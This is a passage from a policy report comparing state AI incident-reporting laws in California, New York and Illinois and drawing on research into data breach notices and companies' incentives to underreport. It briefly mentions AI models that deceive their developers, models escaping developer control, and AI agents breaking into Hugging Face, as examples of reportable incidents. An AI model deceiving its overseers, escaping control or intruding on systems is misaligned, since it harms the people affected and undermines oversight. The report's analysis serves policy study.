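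Small changes in the facts would reverse some of these answers. If the attacker had used stolen weights, three injuries would be more than enough to require a report. A single injury would also be enough if it were caused by a model that had escaped its developer's control. The laws set a low threshold for harm that results from theft or loss of control, but a very high one for harm that a user causes with a model's help.

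The same companies face broader duties in Europe. According to CSIS, a voluntary code of practice under the EU's AI Act sets reporting deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for harm to a person's health. A developer that had signed the code would probably have to report the stolen weights, and perhaps the gas attack, to European authorities without having to report either to any American state.

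### Safety information that does not depend on an incident

The three laws also require developers to disclose safety information even when nothing has gone wrong. Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. They must review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle these matters, while California and Illinois require only a description of their approach. Illinois delays this duty until 2028.

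Developers must publish a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, the report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Illinois requires these summaries to be machine-readable, which would make it easier to compare companies. None of the laws requires developers to disclose how many people use a model or how much work it does, so the reports will not provide the usage data needed to convert incident counts into rates.

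Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. In California a developer can set a different reasonable schedule by notifying Cal OES, but in New York the state's office has to agree to it. These summaries may be the most useful of the required disclosures, because developers often use their most capable models in-house before release, and the summaries could describe near misses that never qualify as critical safety incidents. However, the laws do not prescribe the summaries' contents, so they could contain very little information.

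All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from documents they publish, but they generally must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Illinois adds an independent audit, the first that any state has required of frontier developers. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, but not with the separate section on incident reporting. An auditor may still come across unreported incidents when checking whether the developer follows its own framework, which must include procedures for identifying and responding to incidents. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

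Members of the public may also report critical safety incidents in all three states, but agencies have to review only the reports that developers send. California and Illinois protect employees who disclose serious dangers. California's protections extend to risks from general-purpose models below the 10^26 threshold, so an employee could lawfully warn the attorney general about a danger that the company had no duty to report. CSIS notes that New York dropped the whistleblower provisions from its RAISE Act. The state's attorney general has since opened a confidential portal for AI workers (Laguerre, 2026, *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*).

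### Harms outside the frontier laws

States regulate many AI harms that are too small or too gradual to count as catastrophes. *America's AI Regulation War*, a Roaming Pigs blog post, cites California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, and Colorado's AI Act, on algorithmic discrimination, in which automated decisions treat some groups unfairly. These laws can apply to products built on the same frontier models, but information gathered under them would not automatically reach the offices that receive reports of critical safety incidents. If a chatbot encouraged a user to self-harm, that would be recorded as a critical safety incident only if someone considered it a loss of control.

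As introduced, the Illinois bill titled the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would require both frontier developers and large chatbot providers to report safety incidents through a single system run by the attorney general.

### Narrow thresholds and remaining differences

For now, the high reporting threshold limits the data more than differences between the states do. The gas attack and the stolen weights would probably be missing from all three states' records, so merging the records would not recover them. New York and Illinois also use the definition that, according to the Cal OES official, did not cover the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

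In its findings, the California legislature gives one reason for a narrow law, which is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But the revenue and computing thresholds already exempt most of those companies, and this reason does not justify letting a company with billions in revenue wait until somebody is injured to report stolen weights. A better argument is that a new office with a handful of staff could not handle thousands of minor reports. That would justify limiting reports of trivial incidents, but the theft of a frontier model is serious and unlikely to happen often.

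Lawyers disagree about how much the laws differ. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory template, much as Dunne does. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says New York has created "another unique state standard", citing its 72-hour deadline. Wiley's clients need a separate procedure to meet it, but the deadline makes little difference to an annual count of incidents.

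The different reporting triggers matter more. Suppose that on March 1 a developer has good reason to believe its model deceived it in a way that raised catastrophic risk. It investigates for three weeks and concludes that the risk did not rise. New York and Illinois should have a report by March 4. California may never receive one, because the developer never discovered an actual incident. If such cases were common, New York's total would exceed California's even though both states had the same definition and the same companies. An analyst could correct for this only if developers amended their reports to say that the suspicion was unfounded, which they are not required to do.

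Laws in more states could also break the pattern. The Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, is close to California's law, with a 15-day deadline and the same threshold of 50 casualties. According to CSIS, Michigan's H.B. 4668 would instead let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. It would cover models that cost more than $5 million in computing, if the developer has spent over $100 million on such models within a year. It also keeps an older threshold of 100 deaths. If Michigan enacted the bill unchanged, a disaster that killed 70 people could count as a catastrophe in the other states but not in Michigan, and some cheaper models would be covered only by Michigan's law. CSIS says the bill is not close to final approval.

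The three enacted laws would also differ in effect if the federal government introduced its own reporting rule. California, New York and Illinois can all accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of their own, but Illinois would do so only if the federal rule also required independent audits. A developer that chose this route in New York would have to send the state a copy of every federal report when it filed the original. California and Illinois don't require copies, so their agencies could stop receiving incident reports from developers that chose the federal route.

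## What researchers have learned from breach notices

No government body combines the states' breach notices into one national record, so private organisations have done it. Researchers have used these collections to study whether breaches are becoming more common, how many stay hidden, and whether notification laws protect anybody. One of the main collections belongs to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that has tracked notices since 2005. According to its *Data Breaches*, the collection held 103,883 notices about 39,116 separate breaches on August 19, 2026.

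### From filings to a data set

Researchers start by collecting filings from government websites. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) drew on 20 state agencies, mostly attorneys general, and the federal Department of Health and Human Services. Some agencies post the letter the company sent to consumers, some post only a summary table, and some post both. Agencies can also go months without publishing anything, as Hawaii and Maryland did in the first half of 2026.

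Privacy Rights Clearinghouse then turns the documents into data. Its *Data Breach Chronology FAQ* explains that software converts scanned letters into searchable text, and AI tools extract the facts and classify each breach. Staff did this by hand until 2019, but there were too many notices for them to keep up. The organisation runs automated checks on the AI's output and acknowledges that they can't catch every error.

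Breach notices also contain many duplicates. One breach can produce dozens of filings in different states over many months, and a breach at a payroll company may appear under the names of all its clients. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse standardises company names and groups filings that seem to concern the same event. In the first half of 2026 this reduced 5,429 filings to 1,969 breaches. Since April 2026 its database has also identified the supplier where a breach began, so a researcher can find every affected client with one search (Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, *The Data Breach Chronology Now Tracks Vendors, Subtypes*, 2026).

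This matching depends on names. The yearly summaries of AI incidents from California, New York and Illinois will be anonymous, so if each state lists one incident, an outsider may not be able to tell whether there were three incidents or one.

Victim counts are harder to correct. Many filings give no number, some give the number of residents affected in one state, and others give a national total. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse uses the largest number in any filing about the breach. This avoids counting people twice when several states receive the same national total, but it undercounts when each filing counts only one state's residents. In the earlier example of a retailer that lost data on 4,500 people, 900 in each of five states, the rule would give a total of 900 unless a filing included the national figure.

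Finally, each breach gets a cause, such as hacking, an insider, a lost device or accidental disclosure. If the public filings don't support any of these, the cause is recorded as "unknown".

These choices can change the results a great deal. In its annual report for 2025, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counted 375 million people affected by breaches with a filing that year. More than half of that total came from one late filing about the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims. Assigning each breach to the year of its first notice reduced the 2025 total to 148 million. In the same report, 50 percent of breaches had an unknown cause. After rebuilding the database in early 2026, the organisation reported a share of 34 percent for the first half of that year and said the share had been rising. The drop from 50 to 34 percent therefore probably reflects the new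 coding, and only figures from the same version of the database are safe to compare.

### Three data sets and their disagreements

The Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC), another nonprofit, keeps its own list. It has included breaches reported by credible news media as well as those reported to attorneys general, whereas Privacy Rights Clearinghouse now uses only government sources. The Department of Health and Human Services runs a third source, the federal health-breach portal, which lists breaches that healthcare organisations and their contractors report under HIPAA. The ITRC figures in the table come from the organisation's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026), and the portal figures come from The HIPAA Journal's *Report Shows Surge in Malicious Insider Incidents; Mega Data Breaches* (2026).

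| Data set | Size in the first half of 2026 | Information about causes |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Rights Clearinghouse | 1,969 breaches, 343 million people | No broad cause for 34 percent |
| ITRC | 1,803 compromises, 471 million victim notices | No method of attack for 76 percent |
| Federal health portal | 28.8 million people | Broad labels such as "Hacking/IT Incident" |

One event accounts for most of the people in the first two rows. In April 2026 attackers broke into Canvas, a platform that thousands of schools use for coursework, and claimed to have data on 275 million users. A Wisconsin listing repeated that figure, and both organisations included it in their totals. Instructure, which owns Canvas, never confirmed a number. Only two of the fifteen public filings about the breach gave their own counts, which Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found added up to about 18,400 people. Analysts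 trying to measure the largest breach of the half-year therefore have to choose between the attackers' unconfirmed claim and a count that is obviously far too small.

Much of the remaining gap between the two totals comes from breaches that the state filings missed or understated. The HIPAA Journal lists a breach at the clothing company Under Armour among the ITRC's largest, with 72.7 million victim notices. In the government filings that Privacy Rights Clearinghouse collected, the second-largest breach of the period affected only 7 million people, so those filings cannot have contained a figure close to 72.7 million for Under Armour.

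The totals for healthcare differ too. For the first half of 2026, the ITRC counted 11.7 million affected patients, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counted 20.2 million, and the federal portal listed 28.8 million. Different classifications may explain part of the gap, since the portal includes contractors that another data set could list as business services.

The two nonprofits, the Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC) and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, even disagree about whether breaches are increasing. The ITRC's *H1 2025 Data Breach Analysis* (2025) recorded 1,732 compromises in the first half of 2025, and its count for the first half of 2026 was 4 percent higher. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's count fell by about 10 percent over the same period, although later filings may raise it. The ITRC's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026) reports a 79 percent rise over five years, while Privacy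 Rights Clearinghouse has found between about 3,300 and 4,200 new breaches every year since 2020, with no steady increase.

### Were breaches growing?

This disagreement goes back to at least the early 2010s, when security companies reported alarming increases in data breaches. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) tested those claims in *Hype and heavy tails*, using Privacy Rights Clearinghouse data that listed 4,571 breaches between 2005 and September 2015. They used the 2,253 breaches, slightly under half, that had usable counts of exposed records.

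Breach sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that a few enormous breaches account for most of the total. Averages are therefore a poor guide to the trend, because one huge breach can make a year look like a crisis and the next look like a recovery, even if the underlying risk hasn't changed.

Edwards and colleagues found that breach sizes fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, with a skewed version for accidental breaches. The number of breaches per day fitted a negative binomial distribution, which allows more variation than events arriving at a constant average rate would show. To test for trends, they modelled the typical size and frequency over time as a constant, a straight line or a more complex curve, and chose between these using a statistical criterion that penalises extra terms to avoid fitting noise. A constant was the best model for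 both, meaning they found no trend in either. The median accidental breach exposed 383 records and the median malicious one 3,141, and neither figure changed over the decade. Breaches of 500,000 records or more also showed no trend.

The researchers also used the model to estimate how often increases as large as those in alarming reports would occur by chance. The security company Symantec reported 62 percent more breaches in 2013 than in 2012. In 10,000 simulated histories with no underlying trend, a jump of that size occurred in 14 percent of year-to-year comparisons. Symantec also reported a 493 percent rise in exposed records, but this included a breach first reported at 200 million records and later revised to 3.1 million. The corrected rise was 282 percent, and the simulations produced a rise that large 17.6 percent of the time.

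This is good evidence against reading much into one year's change, but weaker evidence that breaches were stable. The data covered only breaches that became public, and the number of states with notification laws grew from 9 at the end of 2005 to 47 by 2015. If the laws brought more breaches to light, a flat count could hide a real decline. The collection was also incomplete, since Privacy Rights Clearinghouse listed 330 breaches for 2014 and the ITRC listed 783. Because the economy stores far more data each year, a steady number of breaches might also mean that any given record had become safer, but the count alone can't establish that.

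Forecasts from such data are also fragile. The journal article put the chance of another breach of at least 80 million records within three years at 25.7 percent. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest 2015), a draft from the year before, had put it at 7.8 percent. Catastrophic AI incidents would presumably have a heavy tail too.

### How state rules change the count

Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017), in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, used the differences between state laws to estimate how many breaches stay hidden. They had noticed that in 2014, letters published by four state attorneys general accounted for about 40 percent of the breaches on the ITRC's list, although those states had only 14 percent of the country's firms. Either companies in those states were unusually careless, or publication revealed breaches that stayed hidden elsewhere.

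Researchers sorted 1,502 breaches from 2014 and 2015 by state, year and sector, which gave 478 counts. They divided each count by the number of organisations in that sector and state, so that big states would not rank higher just because of their size. They then estimated how the rate of publicly known breaches varied with the rules in each state's law. Their central assumption was that companies in the same sector are equally likely to suffer a breach whichever state they are in.

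States whose attorney general published the notices had 43 percent more known breaches, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 93 percent. States where companies had to notify an attorney general who kept the notices private had only 5 percent more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A duty to notify credit reporting agencies was associated with 34 percent more known breaches, and harm tests with 21 percent fewer. Limits on fines and a right for consumers to sue had no clear effect.

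The sizes of the known breaches support the idea that publication matters. Where companies had to notify neither the attorney general nor the credit agencies, the median known breach involved 2,929 records. Where they had to notify only an attorney general who didn't publish the notices, the median was 6,000. Medians were lower under every other combination of rules. Small breaches seem to become public mainly when an official posts them, while large ones have so many victims that someone is likely to tell a reporter.

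Bisogni and colleagues used these effects to estimate that the public would have learned of 1,264 breaches in 2015, instead of 781, if every state had published its notices, required notice to credit agencies and dropped its harm test. Even that may be a small part of the total. Companies in the Netherlands, where the authority kept notices private, reported 2,300 breaches in the first three months of 2017. Bisogni and colleagues suspect that Dutch companies reported too much out of caution, but American companies may also detect or report very few breaches.

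The 21 percent figure for harm tests deserves less confidence than the others. The ITRC assigns each breach to the state where the company has its headquarters, but the duty to notify depends on where the victims live. To check whether this distorted the results, Bisogni and colleagues repeated the analysis without finance and general business, the sectors with the most multistate companies. They describe the results as robust, but the effect of harm tests disappeared. The effect of publication shrank to about 28 percent and was no longer statistically clear, while the effect of notifying credit agencies remained, at 24 percent. Most of the remaining breaches were in healthcare, where many organisations follow federal rules instead of their state's harm test, which might explain why the effect of harm tests disappeared. Nobody has measured precisely how many breaches these tests conceal.

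The finding about publication bears directly on the AI laws, because all three states will keep their incident reports confidential.

### A natural experiment on identity theft

States adopted breach laws slowly, which gave researchers a natural experiment. They could compare states that had a law with states that did not have one yet, much like a treatment group and a control group.

Because identity theft was rising nearly everywhere, the main study compared changes in states that had passed a law with changes in states that had not, using data from 50 states. In an invented example, reports of identity theft in State A rise from 100 to 110 per 100,000 people in the year after it passes a law. In State B, which has no law, they rise from 80 to 96. If State A had followed the same path as State B, its figure would have risen by 16, to 116. The method attributes the difference of 6 reports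 per 100,000 people to the law.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average. They used complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) between 2002 and 2009, and an earlier draft by Romanosky and colleagues sets out the design. They divided the eight years into half-years, which gave 800 observations. Their model was, in essence:

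*identity theft = state effect + period effect + b × law + other factors + error*

"Law" is 1 if the state had a law in force during that half-year and 0 otherwise, and b is the effect of the law. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as California always having more identity theft than North Dakota. The period effect accounts for nationwide changes. The other factors included income, unemployment, other kinds of fraud, and laws that let consumers freeze their credit files.

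The method fails if states passed laws because identity theft was getting worse. Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft had acted earlier or faster. The timing seems to have depended a lot on accidents of procedure. The sponsor of California's law attributed it partly to a spelling error and "the intellectual quirks of a lame-duck Senator".

The effect of breach notification laws on identity theft is still uncertain. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* reports that the draft study estimated a 5.7 percent reduction, while a 2008 version with fewer years of data found no statistically significant effect. Identity theft complaints also cover only a small share of cases. California had the most complaints in 2009, at just over 42,000, while one survey put the number of victims nationwide at 8.9 million in 2005. In another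 survey, 56 percent of victims did not know how the thief had got their data.

It is also unclear whether the 6 percent refers to all identity theft or only to theft caused by breaches, because the FTC data include identity theft from every source, such as stolen wallets. Romanosky and colleagues argue that the other sources don't bias the estimate, which holds for the number of thefts prevented but not necessarily for the percentage. If the laws cut all identity theft by 6.1 percent, and breaches caused 35 percent of it, the highest share the paper cites, the laws would have prevented about 17 percent of the thefts that breaches caused.

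Other biases probably make the laws look less effective than they were. People who receive a breach notice may be more likely to complain to the FTC if something goes wrong. A national company that improves its security because of California's law also protects people in Alabama, which narrows the difference between states with and without laws.

Later researchers have had more years of data. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) returned to the connection between breaches, identity theft and notification laws. By then, surveys put the annual number of identity theft victims at 16.7 million. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) uses a data set of FTC reports going back to 2000. Its method, synthetic control, compares each state with a weighted blend of other states, chosen to match it closely before it passed its law. Kesari also objects to treating all breach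 laws as the same. They differ in whether companies must tell a regulator, whether consumers can sue and how likely harm must be before notice is required. Researchers could use these differences to learn which provisions work.

None of these comparisons would have been possible if Congress had passed a single law in 2003, because everybody would have come under the same rule on the same day, leaving researchers with no control group. The identity theft studies also needed a measure of harm that didn't depend on the laws under study. Romanosky and colleagues avoided using the number of reported breaches, since a law that forces companies to disclose breaches will make them appear to increase. They used complaints to the FTC instead, which were collected the same way in states with and without a law.

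The AI laws offer a poorer natural experiment than the breach laws did. They cover the same few companies and require reports regardless of where the victims live, so there will be no unaffected states to compare with. No federal agency keeps a consistent count of AI harms by state, either. The laws do allow one comparison that breach researchers never had. The three states should mostly receive the same reports, so any difference in their counts should come from the rules or from how the companies read them. With perhaps a handful of reports a year, it would take a long time to learn much from this comparison.

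### Did companies spend more on security?

Legislators hoped that the embarrassment of a public notice would push companies to protect data better, but there is little evidence that it did. Romanosky and colleagues cite a 2007 study as a sign that companies were investing in security after the laws passed. Bisogni and colleagues cite research from 2003 which found that breaches drive security spending, but the first notice law, California's, took effect only that year. Those results can't separate the effect of having to disclose a breach from the effect of suffering one.

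Studies of share prices and sales give a rough idea of the pressure on companies. One found that share prices fell 0.6 percent on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, but the effect soon faded. Another found a loss of 2.1 percent within two days. A third found that companies' sales grew in the year after a breach relative to those of similar companies without one. A large company could absorb losses of this size. Hospitals seem to suffer more, since one study found that patients made fewer visits over the three years after a breach.

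*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether disclosure laws are effective "far from settled", more than twenty years after California passed the first one. Security budgets are mostly private, and breach notices contain nothing about them.

### The disappearing cause

Breach notices have become much less informative about how breaches happen. In 2021, 93 percent of the notices tracked by the Identity Theft Resource Center (ITRC) included information about the attack vector, the method the attacker used. Only 35 percent included a root cause in the first half of 2024, and 31 percent did a year later (Insurance Journal, 2025). For 2025 as a whole, 30 percent of companies provided details (Insurance Journal, *ITRC*, 2026). In the first half of 2026 the figure was 24 percent, the lowest the ITRC has recorded, and 1,378 notices omitted the attack vector.

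Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found a milder version of the same trend, with the share of breaches lacking even a broad cause rising from 22.6 percent in 2022 to 33.8 percent in the first half of 2026. Its figure is lower partly because it needs less detail to assign a cause. A letter that mentions unauthorised access to a network may be enough to classify a breach as hacking, even though it doesn't show whether the attacker used a stolen password or a software flaw. In the 2025 data, 1,647 breaches had a public letter. Only 17 percent of those letters mentioned a specific method such as phishing or ransomware, and 80 percent referred to "suspicious activity".

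State agencies are responsible for some of the decline because more of them now publish a summary table without the letter. The share of breaches with a public letter fell from 70 to 62 percent between 2022 and 2026. But Privacy Rights Clearinghouse also found that among breaches with a public letter, the share it could not classify had more than doubled. Companies must therefore be writing less in their letters, in large part because of lawsuits.

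The ITRC's president, James E. Lee, blames the decline in notices that give a cause on state laws that "simply do not work". The laws do permit vague notices, but differences among them are unlikely to explain the decline, because all fifty states already had a law in 2021, when nearly every notice still gave a cause.

### What the notices could and could not answer

Of the six tests of usable data, breach notices do best on access. Anyone can search the collections, and researchers at more than 250 institutions have used the one from Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. The laws did not provide shared definitions. Private organisations supplied them years later by sorting fifty states' filings into common categories. The notices cover only some breaches, and nobody knows what share. They do show that breaches happen constantly, which kinds of organisation suffer them, and roughly how large most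 are.

Breach notices often reach customers months after the breach. Bisogni and colleagues studied letters from four states and found that companies took an average of 44 days to send a notice after discovering a breach. Among California notices from 2020 to 2025, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found a median of 136 days between the breach and the notice.

To calculate breach rates from notices, researchers need a count of organisations from another source. Bisogni and colleagues used census counts of firms, and found about 12 times as many known breaches per organisation in education as in retail and other business. Schools may be that much worse at protecting data, but the retail and business rate could also be low because companies miss breaches or don't report them. Accidental disclosures made up an unusually small share of the breaches in that sector, and Bisogni and colleagues suspect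 that many go unnoticed or unreported.

Breach notices are least useful for learning which defences work. To learn that, researchers would need to know the cause of each breach, the protections the company had in place, and the same information about companies that withstood attacks. Even if every company reported with complete candour, the notices would leave out the companies that withstood attacks, because they had no breach to report.

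### One law or fifty

Having fifty separate state laws, which people often blame for the poor quality of breach data, explains only some of the data's faults. A single federal law with the same content would have produced the rest.

| Fault in the data | Would one federal law with the same content fix it? |
|---|---|
| Several filings about one breach | Yes, except where a supplier's clients each file their own |
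| Counts limited to one state's residents | Yes, if the company knows the national total |
| Different thresholds and harm tests | They would be uniform, but companies would still judge harm privately |
| Reports that agencies keep to themselves | Only if the federal agency published them |
| Missing causes | No |
| Breaches that nobody detects | No |
| No denominator | No |

News reports suggested that in December 2024 attackers took data on as many as 62 million students from PowerSchool, which runs student records systems. Public filings accounted for fewer than 900,000 people, about 800,000 of them in one Texas notice. Most filings gave the number of victims as unknown. A federal form that asked for a national total would have helped only partly. PowerSchool told Iowa that it had no access to data that some school districts kept on their own computers, so those districts would have had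 to file separately under any law.

The federal health portal gives some idea of how a uniform system would perform, because HIPAA applies the same rule in every state. The portal lists each breach with the number of people affected. For the first half of 2026, it listed seven breaches that each affected more than a million people, at organizations including a hospital in Texas, a benefits company in Washington and New York City's public hospital system. The HIPAA Journal reproduces the portal's entries for all seven, and each entry gives the type of breach as "Hacking/IT Incident".

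## Why and how companies limit what they report

A data breach notice that gives only "hacking" as the cause of the breach usually complies with the law. Some companies write such notices because they know nothing more, but others know much more and have reasons to withhold it. AI developers will often have the same reasons.

### When reporting pays

Suppose that a company cares only about money. It will report an incident if reporting costs less than it expects to lose by keeping quiet:

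*R < p × (F + D)*

R is the cost of reporting, including lawyers' fees and the trouble that follows. If the company stays silent, p is the chance that somebody finds out, F is the fine for failing to report, and D is the other damage it suffers if found out, such as lawsuits and lost customers.

SB 53 caps the fine, F, at $1 million per violation. In a hypothetical case, reporting an incident would cost a developer $2 million. If the developer stayed silent and the incident came out anyway, it would face the maximum fine plus $20 million in business and legal costs. The developer puts the chance of that at 5 percent, so the expected cost of silence is 5 percent of $21 million, or $1.05 million. Because this is less than the cost of reporting, the developer does not report.

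| | Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery | Fine plus damage | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2m | 5% | $21m | $1.05m | Silence |
| Fine rises to $3m, the New York and Illinois maximum for repeat violations | $2m | 5% | $23m | $1.15m | Silence |
| Audits or whistleblowers triple the chance of discovery | $2m | 15% | $21m | $3.15m | Report |
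| Protection from liability cuts the cost of reporting | $0.5m | 5% | $21m | $1.05m | Report |

Tripling the fine makes almost no difference here. The fine would have to exceed $20 million to persuade the developer to report, but a chance of discovery just above 9.5 percent would be enough with the fine still at $1 million. Legal protection for whistleblowing employees raises that chance, and the safe harbours some people propose for AI developers would lower the cost of reporting.

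In this example, the developer's main reason to report is to avoid losing $20 million through public exposure. If the state imposed the fine without publicizing it, staying silent would cost less than reporting even if discovery were certain, because the fine is half the cost of reporting.

The rule is crude, since many companies report because the law requires it and the people within a company have different interests, but it does show which numbers matter.

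### Penalties without audits

Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, worked out a fuller version of this rule. Their model has two companies with connected computer systems, so a breach at one can spread to the other. Each company decides how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches it detects. The authority uses the reports to advise the other company, audits some of the companies that reported nothing, and fines any where it finds an unreported breach.

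A company that reports bears a disclosure cost, q. A company that an audit catches bears the same cost and also pays a fine, S. Reporting is therefore the cheaper choice only if the probability of an audit is at least

*q / (q + S)*

Without audits, no fine is large enough to make a company report, because the company would never have to pay it. In this model, exposure costs a company no more than reporting does, so the fine is the only extra penalty for hiding an incident. If disclosure costs $2 million and the fine is $1 million, the authority has to audit with a probability of at least two-thirds. In the earlier example, the figure was 9.5 percent because public exposure cost ten times as much as a report.

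Laube and Böhme doubted that regulators could audit enough companies. If the fine equals the disclosure cost, each company must face a 50 percent chance of an audit. Germany had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees, so enforcement would take about 40,000 audits. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a state could audit all of them every year. However, audits in the model find every breach. If real auditors found half of the unreported incidents, auditing every developer would create only a 50 percent chance of discovery, which is too low in the example with a $2 million disclosure cost. The compulsory audits in Illinois do not cover incident reporting.

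The model predicts that mandatory reporting benefits society only when breaches spread easily between companies, disclosure costs little, companies detect most breaches, and the authority is good at turning reports into advice. This may be too pessimistic, because the model counts fines as a loss to society, although the state receives the money, and leaves out harm to customers. But it also leaves out the cost of audits, which would make reporting look less beneficial. None of these choices affects the simpler point that a penalty for not reporting works only if there is some way to discover unreported incidents. In practice, hackers, customers, employees and journalists also expose incidents, so a company that hides one may be caught even where nobody audits.

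A company can limit what it reports by not looking for incidents, deciding that an event falls below the reporting threshold, reporting late, or leaving out the cause. Several of these can be legal.

### Not looking

An audit can show that a company failed to report a breach, but not whether the company knew about it. Laube and Böhme assume that companies fail to detect 20 percent of breaches, a figure the two consider optimistic. So once audits are frequent enough to make companies report everything they detect, the only companies left to fine are those that did not know they had been breached.

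The state AI laws avoid this unfairness because their deadlines start only once a developer knows of an incident or reasonably believes one has happened. But a developer that never examines its logs may therefore have nothing to report. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) presents a companion model in which companies under a reporting duty spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, although some enforcement practices reverse this. A fine for undetected breaches gives companies a reason to look, but the AI laws have no such fine. They do require large developers to publish their procedures for identifying incidents, so a developer could face consequences for ignoring its own procedures.

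There is little direct evidence that companies deliberately avoid finding out what went wrong. Some comes from *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on 69 interviews held between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with cyberattacks. Outside lawyers often run the response to an attack and hire the investigators. Investigators said they were wary of suggesting tests that the lawyers had not requested, and some depended on a few law firms for much of their work. One said that an investigator who tried to sell a client additional services on an early call would not get the next job. An investigation can therefore be limited to the questions the lawyers want answered.

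### Deciding that an event does not count

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about cyberattacks that materially damage their business, and managers are the first to judge which attacks are material. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) examined 276 attacks on 156 listed companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it or at the same time. In 47, the company had known about the attack for at least two days but had not disclosed it when an outsider revealed it. Companies treated the remaining 86 attacks as immaterial, sometimes by not responding to reports about them.

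The attacks that companies withheld seem to have been worse than the ones they disclosed. Share prices fell by an average of 0.7 percent in the month after a company disclosed an attack and by 3.6 percent in the month after outsiders revealed a withheld one. Companies' own damage estimates and an index of severity also indicated that the withheld attacks were worse.

Withholding the worst news makes sense if investors can't tell which silent companies have something to hide. If investors think there is a 10 percent chance that a silent company is hiding an attack that would cut its value by 5 percent, they will mark down its shares by 0.5 percent. A manager then does better to disclose an attack that would lower the share price by 0.3 percent, but to keep quiet about one that would lower it by 4 percent.

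Amir and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate how suspicious investors must be before managers disclose. They assumed disclosed losses were spread evenly between zero and the largest loss a manager would disclose. That largest loss is then twice the average disclosed loss, or 1.44 percent. Dividing it by 3.56 percent, the average loss from a withheld attack, gives about 40 percent. Managers at that limit disclose only when investors already think it about 40 percent likely that the company has suffered an attack.

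This estimate is rough. Part of the fall in price after an exposure may be punishment for the secrecy, in which case the true figure is above 40 percent. Serious attacks are also more likely to come to light, so the 47 cases may be worse than the withheld attacks that stayed hidden, which nobody can study. Still, the result suggests that companies can leave serious incidents out of their reports as well as trivial ones, although an AI incident that has killed somebody is harder to hide than a stolen database.

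How much a law leaves to managers' judgement also seems to affect what companies report. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) studied managers who traded their company's shares while an attack was still secret. Managers did this less where state law clearly required them to report the attack, and more where the threshold depended on their discretion. The study measured trading, not reporting, but the finding is consistent with the lower number of known breaches in states whose laws have a harm test. In the AI laws, the rule on deceptive models leaves the most to the developer's discretion.

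### Reporting late

*Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws* (Bisogni, 2016) analysed 445 letters that companies sent to consumers in 2014, collected from the websites of the attorneys general of California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont. In letters that gave the date the company discovered the breach, the average time from discovery to notification was 38 days. The average was shortest for accidental disclosures (33 days) and longest for wrongdoing by insiders (45 days).

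Some of this delay is unavoidable, because a company needs time to establish whose data it has lost. Schools took 50 days on average and financial firms 34, a difference that may reflect staffing more than honesty. Most of the time that customers went uninformed passed before the company had discovered the breach. Among the 163 letters used to measure detection, the average gap between breach and discovery was 113 days, and for hacking it was 158.

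The 38-day average may be too low because 173 of the 445 letters did not include the date the company discovered the breach. Companies that waited a long time had good reason to omit that date, and most states did not require it.

The AI laws have a similar gap. A report must include the date of the incident but not the date the developer learned of it. An agency that receives a report in June about an event in March therefore can't tell from the required items whether the developer reported late. The agency would have to ask the developer when it learned of the event.

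### Leaving out the cause

In 2014 most companies still explained roughly what had happened. Bisogni classed 92 percent of the 445 letters to consumers as transparent about the event, though a letter qualified if it gave any two of the type of event, its cause and the company's response. None of these letters gave the number of people affected, although letters to attorneys general about the same breaches often did.

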